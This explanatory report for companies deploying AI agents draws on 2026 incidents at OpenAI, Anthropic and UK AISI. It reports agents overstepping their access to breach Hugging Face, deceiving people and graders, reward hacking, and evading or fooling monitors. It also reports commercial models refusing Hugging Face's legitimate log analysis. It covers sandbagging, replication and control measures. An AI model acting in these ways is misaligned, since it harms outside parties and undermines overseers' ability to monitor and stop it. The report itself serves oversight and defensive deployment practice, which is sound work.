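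Others would put propensity first, because capabilities do little harm if an agent has no tendency to misuse them. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In early July, OpenAI closed one flaw and agents that were still trying to cheat found another within days, which supports the researchers' view.

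A lower propensity may not be enough when there are many agents. If the roughly hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured with its commercial harness had applied to joining the board, about 12 agents would have joined instead of 1,200. Those 12 could still have shared a discovery. Propensity also changes with the situation, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently once it finds hundreds of others breaking the rules.

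Expected harm depends on how often an agent misbehaves and how much damage it can do each time, so the agent's propensity to misbehave doesn't belong in a ranking of its capabilities. A deployer can only estimate how often an agent will misbehave, but can make some kinds of damage impossible by withdrawing access. Among the capabilities, access to outside services should rank first for most deployers, provided they count shared internal services as outside. Code execution comes next because it can turn limited access into broad access. Extra instances and persistence mainly multiply what the agent can already do. Replication is unlikely in most deployments, but deployers should still close any route to it because it could permanently leave them unable to stop the agent.

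Based on this ranking, the billing company should start with the package store. It could still let the agent install packages but require a programmer to check and publish the agent's corrections. The agent could then keep fixing bugs but would lose its automatic route through the store to the live servers. The company should also confirm that an agent with permission only to install packages can't write to the store, which was possible at OpenAI. Improving the memory file would reduce the risk much less.

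### Whether replication should hold back a release

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities require stronger safeguards before they release a model. METR treats rogue replication, in which copies of a model obtain money and computers and evade shutdown, as a separate threat model. OpenAI used to include the ability to replicate this way in a category called model autonomy, which could hold back a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made it a "research category" instead, which OpenAI studies but which doesn't hold back a release by itself.

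OpenAI's reason is that the threat model is not mature enough. A category can hold back a release only if it involves a plausible and measurable route to severe harm that did not exist before advanced AI, and if that harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that quietly copies itself to a few machines does not cause harm on that scale by copying alone.

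The definition also excludes replication that relies on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that hacks into a machine to install a copy, as in Palisade's experiment, would therefore fall under cybersecurity. That category may catch many models that could replicate this way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. But a cybersecurity threshold could miss an agent that uses the operator's cloud key to rent a machine for its copy.

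Anthropic made a comparable change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024. Replication had been a threshold that automatically triggered stricter safeguards, and it became a checkpoint that prompts further testing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to OpenAI's approach of defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail, and considers it especially unsuitable for autonomous replication. The objection has some force after July, since nobody at OpenAI had described an attack by agents communicating through a package store. Still, a company can't hold back a release over every danger it can't yet describe or measure.

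OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, brings back part of the idea. Its highest tier for loss of control includes models that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI commits to not deploying a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, so in principle loss of control could hold back a release. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, so its treatment of replication may change.

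Developers use these frameworks to make decisions about a model before anyone knows which credentials and machines a particular customer will give it. So a deployer shouldn't treat a model's release as evidence that the model can't replicate itself with the access the deployer gives it.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies also deploy agents among their own staff, often before the public can use the same models. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined these agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about their use. It studied whether agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

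METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents were much weaker at strategy and stealth than at software engineering, where they completed some projects that would take a human expert weeks.

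To test the monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitoring had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore judged that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems. This protection works only if someone collects the reasoning and acts on the alerts. OpenAI has since estimated that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

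The July incident came less than two months after METR's report. Consistent with METR's findings, the agents were not very skilled at hiding from people, and OpenAI could shut the models down once it understood what was happening. But those findings described a company that was already investigating its agents. OpenAI had investigated the package store twice by early July, and had treated the problem mainly as a compromised service without addressing the agents' habit of working together.

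## Testing whether an agent can and would use them

An inventory lists what the billing company's agent could reach, but not whether the agent has the skill to reach it or how often it would try. Those two questions need different tests.

A capability test directly asks the agent to do something dangerous and gives it every advantage. A single success shows that the agent has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions or stopped too early. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts will usually fail a single try but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

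A propensity test gives the agent an ordinary job, leaves a forbidden method available and counts how often the agent uses it. The conditions should match the deployment so that the test shows typical behaviour. A single run in which the agent uses the forbidden method proves that the behaviour happens, while runs without it only put an upper limit on how common it can be.

### Choices that change the result

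| Choice | Testing capability | Testing propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Whichever gets the most out of the model | The one the agent will run in |
| Time and tokens | As much as a determined attacker could afford | The deployment's limits, plus some runs well beyond them |
| Safeguards | Off | On, then off, to see how much they contribute |
| Instructions | Ask for the dangerous act | Don't mention it |
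| Tasks | Ones that the agent can solve by the intended route | Ordinary work, plus some tasks the agent can't finish |

The tests behind the incidents of July 2026 were capability tests. They ran with misuse filters off, and some of those at OpenAI had very large budgets. They also unintentionally tested propensity, because nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders. The incidents therefore show how the models behaved under conditions that testers had chosen to bring out skill.

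A capability score can also be too high. According to METR, OpenAI's agents developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task within four hours. An agent may score well on such a test because it is good at finding answers, even if it has little skill at the task itself, so testers have to check how it succeeded.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a propensity test might behave better than usual. If it recognises a capability test, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either response makes the agent look safer than it is. But a model that thinks its situation isn't real may also behave worse than it would in deployment.

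Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another model ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it believed that the computers were real but that the people were bots or actors.

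The models were right that the exercise was a simulation. Like the replays of the AISI attack, the test therefore can't distinguish a model that would never harm real people from one that reasons its way into the false belief that they aren't real, as Mythos 5 did on the live internet.

The choice of scenario matters just as much. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out, including Mythos 5, which scored 82% in another simulation. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained on tasks that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct as severe as that in its real incidents, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A deployer should therefore be wary of applying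 a rate measured in one scenario to any other.

### How good the published evidence is

Uuk and colleagues, whose review appeared in October 2026, asked how far the published experiments on loss of control can be trusted. They took eight properties from accounts of how an AI system might escape control and selected 19 studies that tested them. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all. Three of the researchers independently scored each one for three kinds of validity:

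- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the property it names? A model may recognise questions from a public test because it has memorised them, without understanding its own situation.
- **Content validity:** does the test cover the whole property? Copying files to another machine is only part of self-replication.
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. Two scores of "reasonable" with no "insufficient" made a property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study found. Any other combination of scores counted as weak evidence for or against the property.

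| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Range under stricter or more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that happened to fit the training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
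| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: earning reward in unintended ways | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and where it is | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

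Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This verdict reflects evidence that gives most of the properties some support but none of them strong support. They did not calculate it from the eight ratings, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Only one assessment met the standard for a strong judgement, and it went against the risk because Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that models failed tests of situational awareness.

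Replication is rated "speculative" because the two studies behind the rating, both passable, conflict. Pan and colleagues' agents copied themselves to another container, while RepliBench found that models fell short of what autonomous replication requires. Neither study tested the whole process against realistic obstacles. The rating needs careful reading because, under the scoring rules, conflicting evidence gets the same label as no usable evidence.

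The scoring was fairly rough. Of the individual ratings, 79% were "proceed with caution", the middle mark, so the scale is of limited use for telling better studies from worse ones. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. One standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.24. A measure better suited to such lopsided scores gave 0.67.

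Uuk and colleagues also favoured influential studies, so their review probably includes too many striking positive results. They concentrated on capabilities because research on propensity is sparse, which makes the review a better guide to whether models can do something than to whether they would. They add that existing tests mostly examine one property at a time and don't systematically account for how those properties depend on tools such as code execution and web search. Deployers need to know about that dependence when they choose which tools to grant.

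### What newer results change

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the models involved in the 2026 incidents. The newer evidence affects some of its ratings more than others.

Palisade's 2026 experiment adds a positive result for replication, though only on capability. One more positive study of acceptable quality would probably raise the rating to "weakly plausible", because replication would then stand at two assessments against one, and Uuk and colleagues treated three against two as a clear enough direction for situational awareness.

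The evidence on deception has improved more. The main objection to the earlier studies was that researchers had told the models to use deception to pursue a goal, or had strongly steered them towards doing so. That objection doesn't apply to the UK AISI incident, which AISI describes as the first time it had seen such risks this clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It was also unclear whether reward hacking arises outside artificial set-ups. OpenAI has since found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

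The incidents provide much less evidence about self-preservation. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task. The new evidence therefore supports the claim that agents will cross boundaries to finish a task more strongly than the claim that they will seek power or resist shutdown for its own sake. It also comes from accidents rather than experiments designed to distinguish between explanations.

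In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to account for how properties combine. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model that scores near zero on any of them gets a low combined score. To check the combined scores, they ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model reached a harmful objective without a monitoring model detecting it.

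The totals correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, a difference that a test of capability alone would have missed. The result is promising, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built the simulated cases from the same traits that make up the score, so the score is more likely to agree with those cases than with real incidents.

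### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the billing company tests its agent 122 times and sees no bad runs. If the runs are independent and the agent's true rate of bad runs is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^122. When *p* is 2.5%, that chance is just under 5%. Statisticians conventionally rule out only rates that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the company can't rule out a true rate slightly below 2.5%.

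There is a handy shortcut, which is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs, with no bad ones | Highest rate still compatible | Bad runs to allow for in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | About 2.5% | 250 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These limits hold only if the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Three thousand repetitions of one easy repair are hardly any evidence of how the agent will handle a difficult one. The table also shows why testing is a poor defence against rare disasters. If one bad run in 10,000 would be unacceptable, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a higher rate, and taking away the access would be easier.

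When there are some bad runs, the calculation gives a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, so the interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Even that range is misleading, because the 122 runs involved seven models. Mythos 5 had nine bad runs out of 43, or 21%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, or 3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 15%. The other five models had none in 44, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The 8.2% figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Some agents also reused accounts left behind by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent and the real uncertainty is wider than these intervals.

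### Two incident rates that can't be compared

In its July review, Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the two figures measure different things, so this doesn't mean its agents were 1,900 times as dangerous.

| | UK AISI | Anthropic's July review |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, from more than one developer | Claude models only |
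| Tasks | One evaluation on two simulated networks | A large collection of cybersecurity tests |
| Internet access | Open in every run, on purpose | Supposed to be closed, but open by mistake in some runs |
| What counted as a bad run | Unsanctioned action towards real people or organisations | Unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems |
| How investigators looked | Automated scans and expert reading of 122 runs | An AI-assisted search of 141,006 runs |

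Under AISI's definition, a run was bad if the agent wrote to a stranger under a false name, even if the stranger ignored the message, but under Anthropic's, a failed attack would not have counted. The searches also differed, and Anthropic's first one missed a set of records from runs that turned out to have had internet access too. These contained a seventh bad run.

The denominator causes even more trouble. After finding the seventh run, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe. Dividing seven by that number gives about one in 69 million. This rate is lower because the wider search added a great many records in which an agent had little opportunity to attack anyone, not because the models had become safer.

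A count of bad runs also doesn't show how similar they were. In four of Anthropic's first six bad runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same target, whose name was close to that of the fictional target in the exercise. If the exercise had used a different name, the July count might have been two.

For its own agent, the billing company should therefore count the runs in which the agent met an obstacle and had a forbidden way around it, and report bad runs as a share of those. It should also record how long each run lasted, because an agent that works for two minutes has far fewer chances to do damage than one that works for hours. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

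### The effect of the production harness

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model taking ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI compared models given the plain instructions it uses for research with models given the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of a commercial product. The rate was more than a hundred times lower with the commercial setup. OpenAI's report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

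OpenAI gives the size of the reduction but not the starting rate, so a deployer can't work out how often the model still compromises infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would leave 50 such runs in 10,000 if the model originally did this in half of all runs, but only one if it did so in 1%.

One reading of the result is that deployment is much safer for ordinary customers than the July rates suggest. Customers of the commercial products get the harness and the instructions, along with filters that the testers had switched off. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. In each run, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

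The other reading is that safety depends on the harness. The model's weights are the same in both conditions, so whatever inclined it to break into things is still there. A company that builds its own harness may leave out the instructions that made the model safer. Summarizing a long run may also drop them, and an agent with a terminal may be able to edit them.

Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards show that such protection can be very uneven. It applied the filter from Claude Code's automatic mode to the records of its first three incidents. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked so similar to a normal exercise. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment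 was simulated. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Both readings fit OpenAI's result. The first is reasonable for a customer who uses a commercial product unchanged, but anyone who builds or modifies a harness should assume the second. The billing company can measure how much it depends on the harness by running its propensity tests with the full harness, then repeating them with one part removed at a time. If removing a paragraph of instructions makes the rate of bad runs jump, the company should protect that paragraph as carefully as a password.

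### Why realistic tests are dangerous

Tests reveal the most about deployment when they resemble it, with a live internet connection, real services and real people. But if the agent misbehaves in such a test, the harm is also real. Realistic tests become both more informative and more dangerous as agents become more capable. UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that the results would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

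Researchers can't responsibly run realistic tests of the worst outcomes, such as letting a model try to escape permanently to see whether it would succeed. Huang and colleagues explain that they used simulations because loss of control is fully observable only once it has happened. Uuk and colleagues conclude that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties. Weak evidence about these properties may therefore reflect the limits of safe research, and it is a poor guide to whether models have them.

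In a simulation, an agent may again suspect that it is being tested, and simulations are not automatically safe. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their tests off the internet, but agents at both companies reached real systems. Testers can reduce this danger without giving up realism altogether. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and is adding finer control over what agents can contact, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

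A deployer has an easier job than a laboratory. It needs to know whether its agent crosses boundaries, not whether the agent could break into Hugging Face, and it can test this entirely on systems it owns. The billing company could put a working password for an empty database in a file that its agent is likely to read, tell the agent to use only its own account, and give it a task that it can't finish with that account. The password and the database are real, so the agent has less reason to suspect a test, but using them harms nobody.

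The company can leave the decoy in place after deployment and set an alert for its use. Every run in which the agent reads the file but doesn't use the password then adds to the count of clean runs, with almost no extra work. But the count covers only that one temptation, and an agent that ignores a stray password might still write to a stranger or rent a machine.

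## Deciding what to grant and checking that it can be stopped

Suppose the billing company's agent has ignored the decoy password in 300 runs. The company can rule out a misuse rate above about 1%, but someone still has to decide separately whether to grant each permission. One misuse in a hundred runs might be tolerable if the cloud key can only restart a test server, but not if it can also delete customer backups.

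### Four questions for each permission

Asking these questions in a fixed order saves work: does the task need the permission, would a narrower form do, can anyone undo its effects, and who is responsible for it? Apollo's framework covers need and possible harm, but a deployer also needs a named person who is responsible for the permission.

To decide whether to grant the cloud key, the company could count how many of last month's repairs required a restart of the test server. If there were three, a programmer can do the restarts and the company can refuse the key. If there were sixty, the agent needs a way to restart the server, but it still doesn't need a key to the whole cloud account. The harness could hold the key where the agent can't copy it, and offer the agent a tool that restarts only that server. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to keep the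 keys to those models outside the agent's sandbox, for much the same reason.

A restart is easy to recover from, so the company can allow it without approval. For an action that nobody can undo, the company should either set a limit that the agent can't change or have a person take the final step.

The person responsible for a permission should receive the alerts, be allowed to stop the agent without asking anyone, and have a deputy for nights and holidays. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company is now writing down who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The billing company could add a rule that suspends a permission when the person responsible for it leaves, until someone else takes it over.

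### Least privilege and what it costs

Under the rule security engineers call least privilege, a program gets no more access than its task requires. Each of the four capabilities has a narrower form, but the narrower form makes the agent less useful.

| Capability | Narrower form | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Fixed tools, or a terminal on a disposable copy under the agent's own account | Tasks that only a terminal can do, and repairs made directly on live systems |
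| Outside services | A list of approved addresses, a separate key for each kind of action, and limits that the provider enforces | Help from any site or service that nobody thought of in advance |
| Other instances | A cap on the whole group, and no key that can create machines | Speed on large jobs |
| Persistence | Dated notes that expire, credentials that last a few hours, and no scheduled jobs | Long projects that continue unattended, and lessons from old failures |

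Restricting an agent's capabilities can make it much less useful. In a simulated company, Mak and colleagues' agents completed about twice as many tasks with a terminal as with fixed tools. A list of approved addresses would barely affect a refund agent, because it uses the same two services every day, but it would severely limit an agent that researches unfamiliar topics.

AI companies have also accepted slower progress for the sake of security. In its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it was adopting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Earlier in the year, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

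Users also widen narrow permissions that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let some terminal commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code the agent writes, so in effect they gave the agent unlimited terminal access. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

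Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. A second model, called a classifier, checks risky actions before they happen and blocks those it considers dangerous or unauthorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes defaults that restrict all four capabilities. Auto mode ignores standing rules that would let the agent run any code. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from searching for usable credentials, installing scheduled jobs and changing its own permission settings. It also checks a task before the agent hands it to a subagent, because the subagent would treat the agent's instruction as if it came from the user.

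A company can use such defaults as a starting point, but a classifier can be wrong, so they don't replace narrower permissions.

### Whether people can approve every action

Human approval is an alternative to withdrawing access, but it could require a lot of reviewing. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 147 hours to review them, or more than 18 eight-hour days.

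The actions took place over about four and a half days, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The shorter figure of two and a half days covers only the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The actions were also unevenly spread, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for Saturday 11 July alone. Reviewing that day's actions would take 64 hours, or a full shift for eight people.

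This calculation assumes that reviewers read what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when they review a whole plan.

In an experiment that gives more direct evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous.

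Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. The sharp decline over a session is still worrying, because a real engineer also sees many harmless requests before a dangerous one.

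An earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

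A reviewer who misses most dangerous actions may still catch a long attack. If an attack needs ten dangerous actions and the reviewer has an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is about 77%. At the tired reviewer's 5%, that chance is about 40%. Real mistakes are less independent, since someone who approves one strange command will probably approve the next. Catching a dangerous action helps only if somebody then stops the agent.

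It therefore makes sense to require approval for only a small number of actions. If the billing agent takes 1,000 actions a day, checking each for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company would have eight such actions a day and could spend five minutes checking each, or 40 minutes in total. The company has to select these actions by rule, for example every refund above $200, because the agent may not recognise which ones are irreversible.

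An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually leaves three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks on them when necessary, but he switches to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

### What stopping an agent takes

If the agent gets past these limits, someone has to stop it. Ending its process stops the model from choosing new actions, but may leave subagents, credentials and scheduled jobs in place. A company needs a written shutdown procedure, because the people on duty won't have time to work one out during an incident.

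1. Decide quickly. If the person on duty can't show that a serious alert is false within a set time, that person pauses the agent.
2. Block new starts, then end every instance, including programs the agent launched and instances on other accounts.
3. Cut the affected machines off from the network and copy their records before anyone resets them.
4. Cancel every credential the agent held, found or created, at the service that issued it.
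5. Remove scheduled jobs, accounts and planted files, and restore memory to a copy from before the trouble started.
6. Tell everyone whose systems or data the agent may have touched, and say which credentials they should replace.
7. Keep watching for new activity, especially attempts to use the cancelled credentials.

These steps can overlap. If an agent is deleting data, staff should not wait for a perfect copy of the records before stopping it. The company should also expect the stop to cause some damage, such as a half-finished data transfer. Staff will hesitate less if they know how to recover from that.

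On 19 July, an agent created an administrator account in OpenAI's package store at 16:48 UTC. OpenAI began ending the test runs at 17:37 but deleted the account only at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours later. Ten days earlier, agents had obtained access tokens for the store that were valid for a year. Ending the runs alone would have left such access open to later agents.

Notifying affected outsiders can take longer than stopping the agent because the operator first has to identify them. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services in the Hugging Face incident, and committed to notifying the services' owners. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the incidents in its July review.

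Whoever receives such a notice may have as much cleaning up to do as the operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack because commercial AI models refused to analyse the records. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

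The billing company can rehearse a stop in its test environment. It could give an agent two subagents, a temporary key and a job scheduled for an hour later, then ask someone who didn't set up the exercise to stop everything. If the job still runs or the key still works, the procedure is incomplete. The company should also run the exercise at night, when the usual expert is asleep, and measure how long it takes.

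### How long stopping took in 2026

| Incident | First activity | First alert | Recognition | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 April: first known file that agents wrote to the package store; 8 July: internet access that led to Hugging Face | 27 June | 20 July | 29 July, when staff found and shut down the last version of the model |
| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 28 July, within about an hour of the alert |
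| Anthropic, July review | April | None; a review began on 23 July | 24 July | 23 July, when it stopped all cybersecurity tests |
| Anthropic, additional case | January | None; a further search found it | August | The run had ended months earlier |

OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to recognise the cause, and another nine to find the last version of the model. It did notice some of the signs. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI contacted it again about credentials found during OpenAI's internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies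 were investigating the same incident.

The delay on 19 July was shorter, at about five and a half hours. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine running their container.

OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its reasoning monitors is false. Under such a rule, staff would have paused the runs around 12:35, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule would also have applied in June, when staff knew the alert was real. OpenAI is building tools to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and to stop all work of a given type at once.

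A pause rule only works if false alarms are rare. In Anthropic's test, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, 17,600 harmless actions over four days would produce about 70 false alarms, and few companies would tolerate that many pauses. Blocking the single action is enough for most alerts, while a pause suits serious signs, such as an agent reaching a network it shouldn't have been able to contact.

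UK AISI's one-hour response is the best in the table, but that hour began at the alert, when the agents had already been active for up to three days. UK AISI noticed them because one run sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI also had 122 runs to review, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents.

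Anthropic received no alerts from its tests. The Office of Rep. Casar objects that Anthropic's answers give no reason to think its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, since the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that has received no alerts should therefore still read a sample of its agents' records and check that its alarms go off when they should.

### What the law requires

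The EU's code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models who choose to sign it. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. They must test for it, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards, and hold back any model whose remaining risk is too high. They must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by the model itself.

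Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model exfiltrating its own weights. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face break-in, that would have been 20 July, not 27 June, so the deadline gives a company no reason to find out sooner what its agents are doing. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

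Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

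Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which none of the 2026 test incidents did. A model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic grader during a hacking test, and lawyers could disagree about whether that qualifies.

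According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in, but its reporting requirement excludes events during structured testing, and that break-in began during such testing.

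All three are aimed at developers, so they barely apply to the billing company. Its duties come mostly from its contracts and from ordinary law. If its agent exposes customer records in the EU, for instance, data protection law generally requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, which it can't do without a record of what the agent read.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

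A fully autonomous agent would act with no one approving its actions or able to override it. The case against building one is that people give up more control with each step towards full autonomy, while the last step adds little usefulness. An agent that runs all night but can be stopped does nearly as much work as one that can't be stopped. The override matters most when every other safeguard has failed, as happened at OpenAI. Testing can't replace the override when the danger is a rare disaster.

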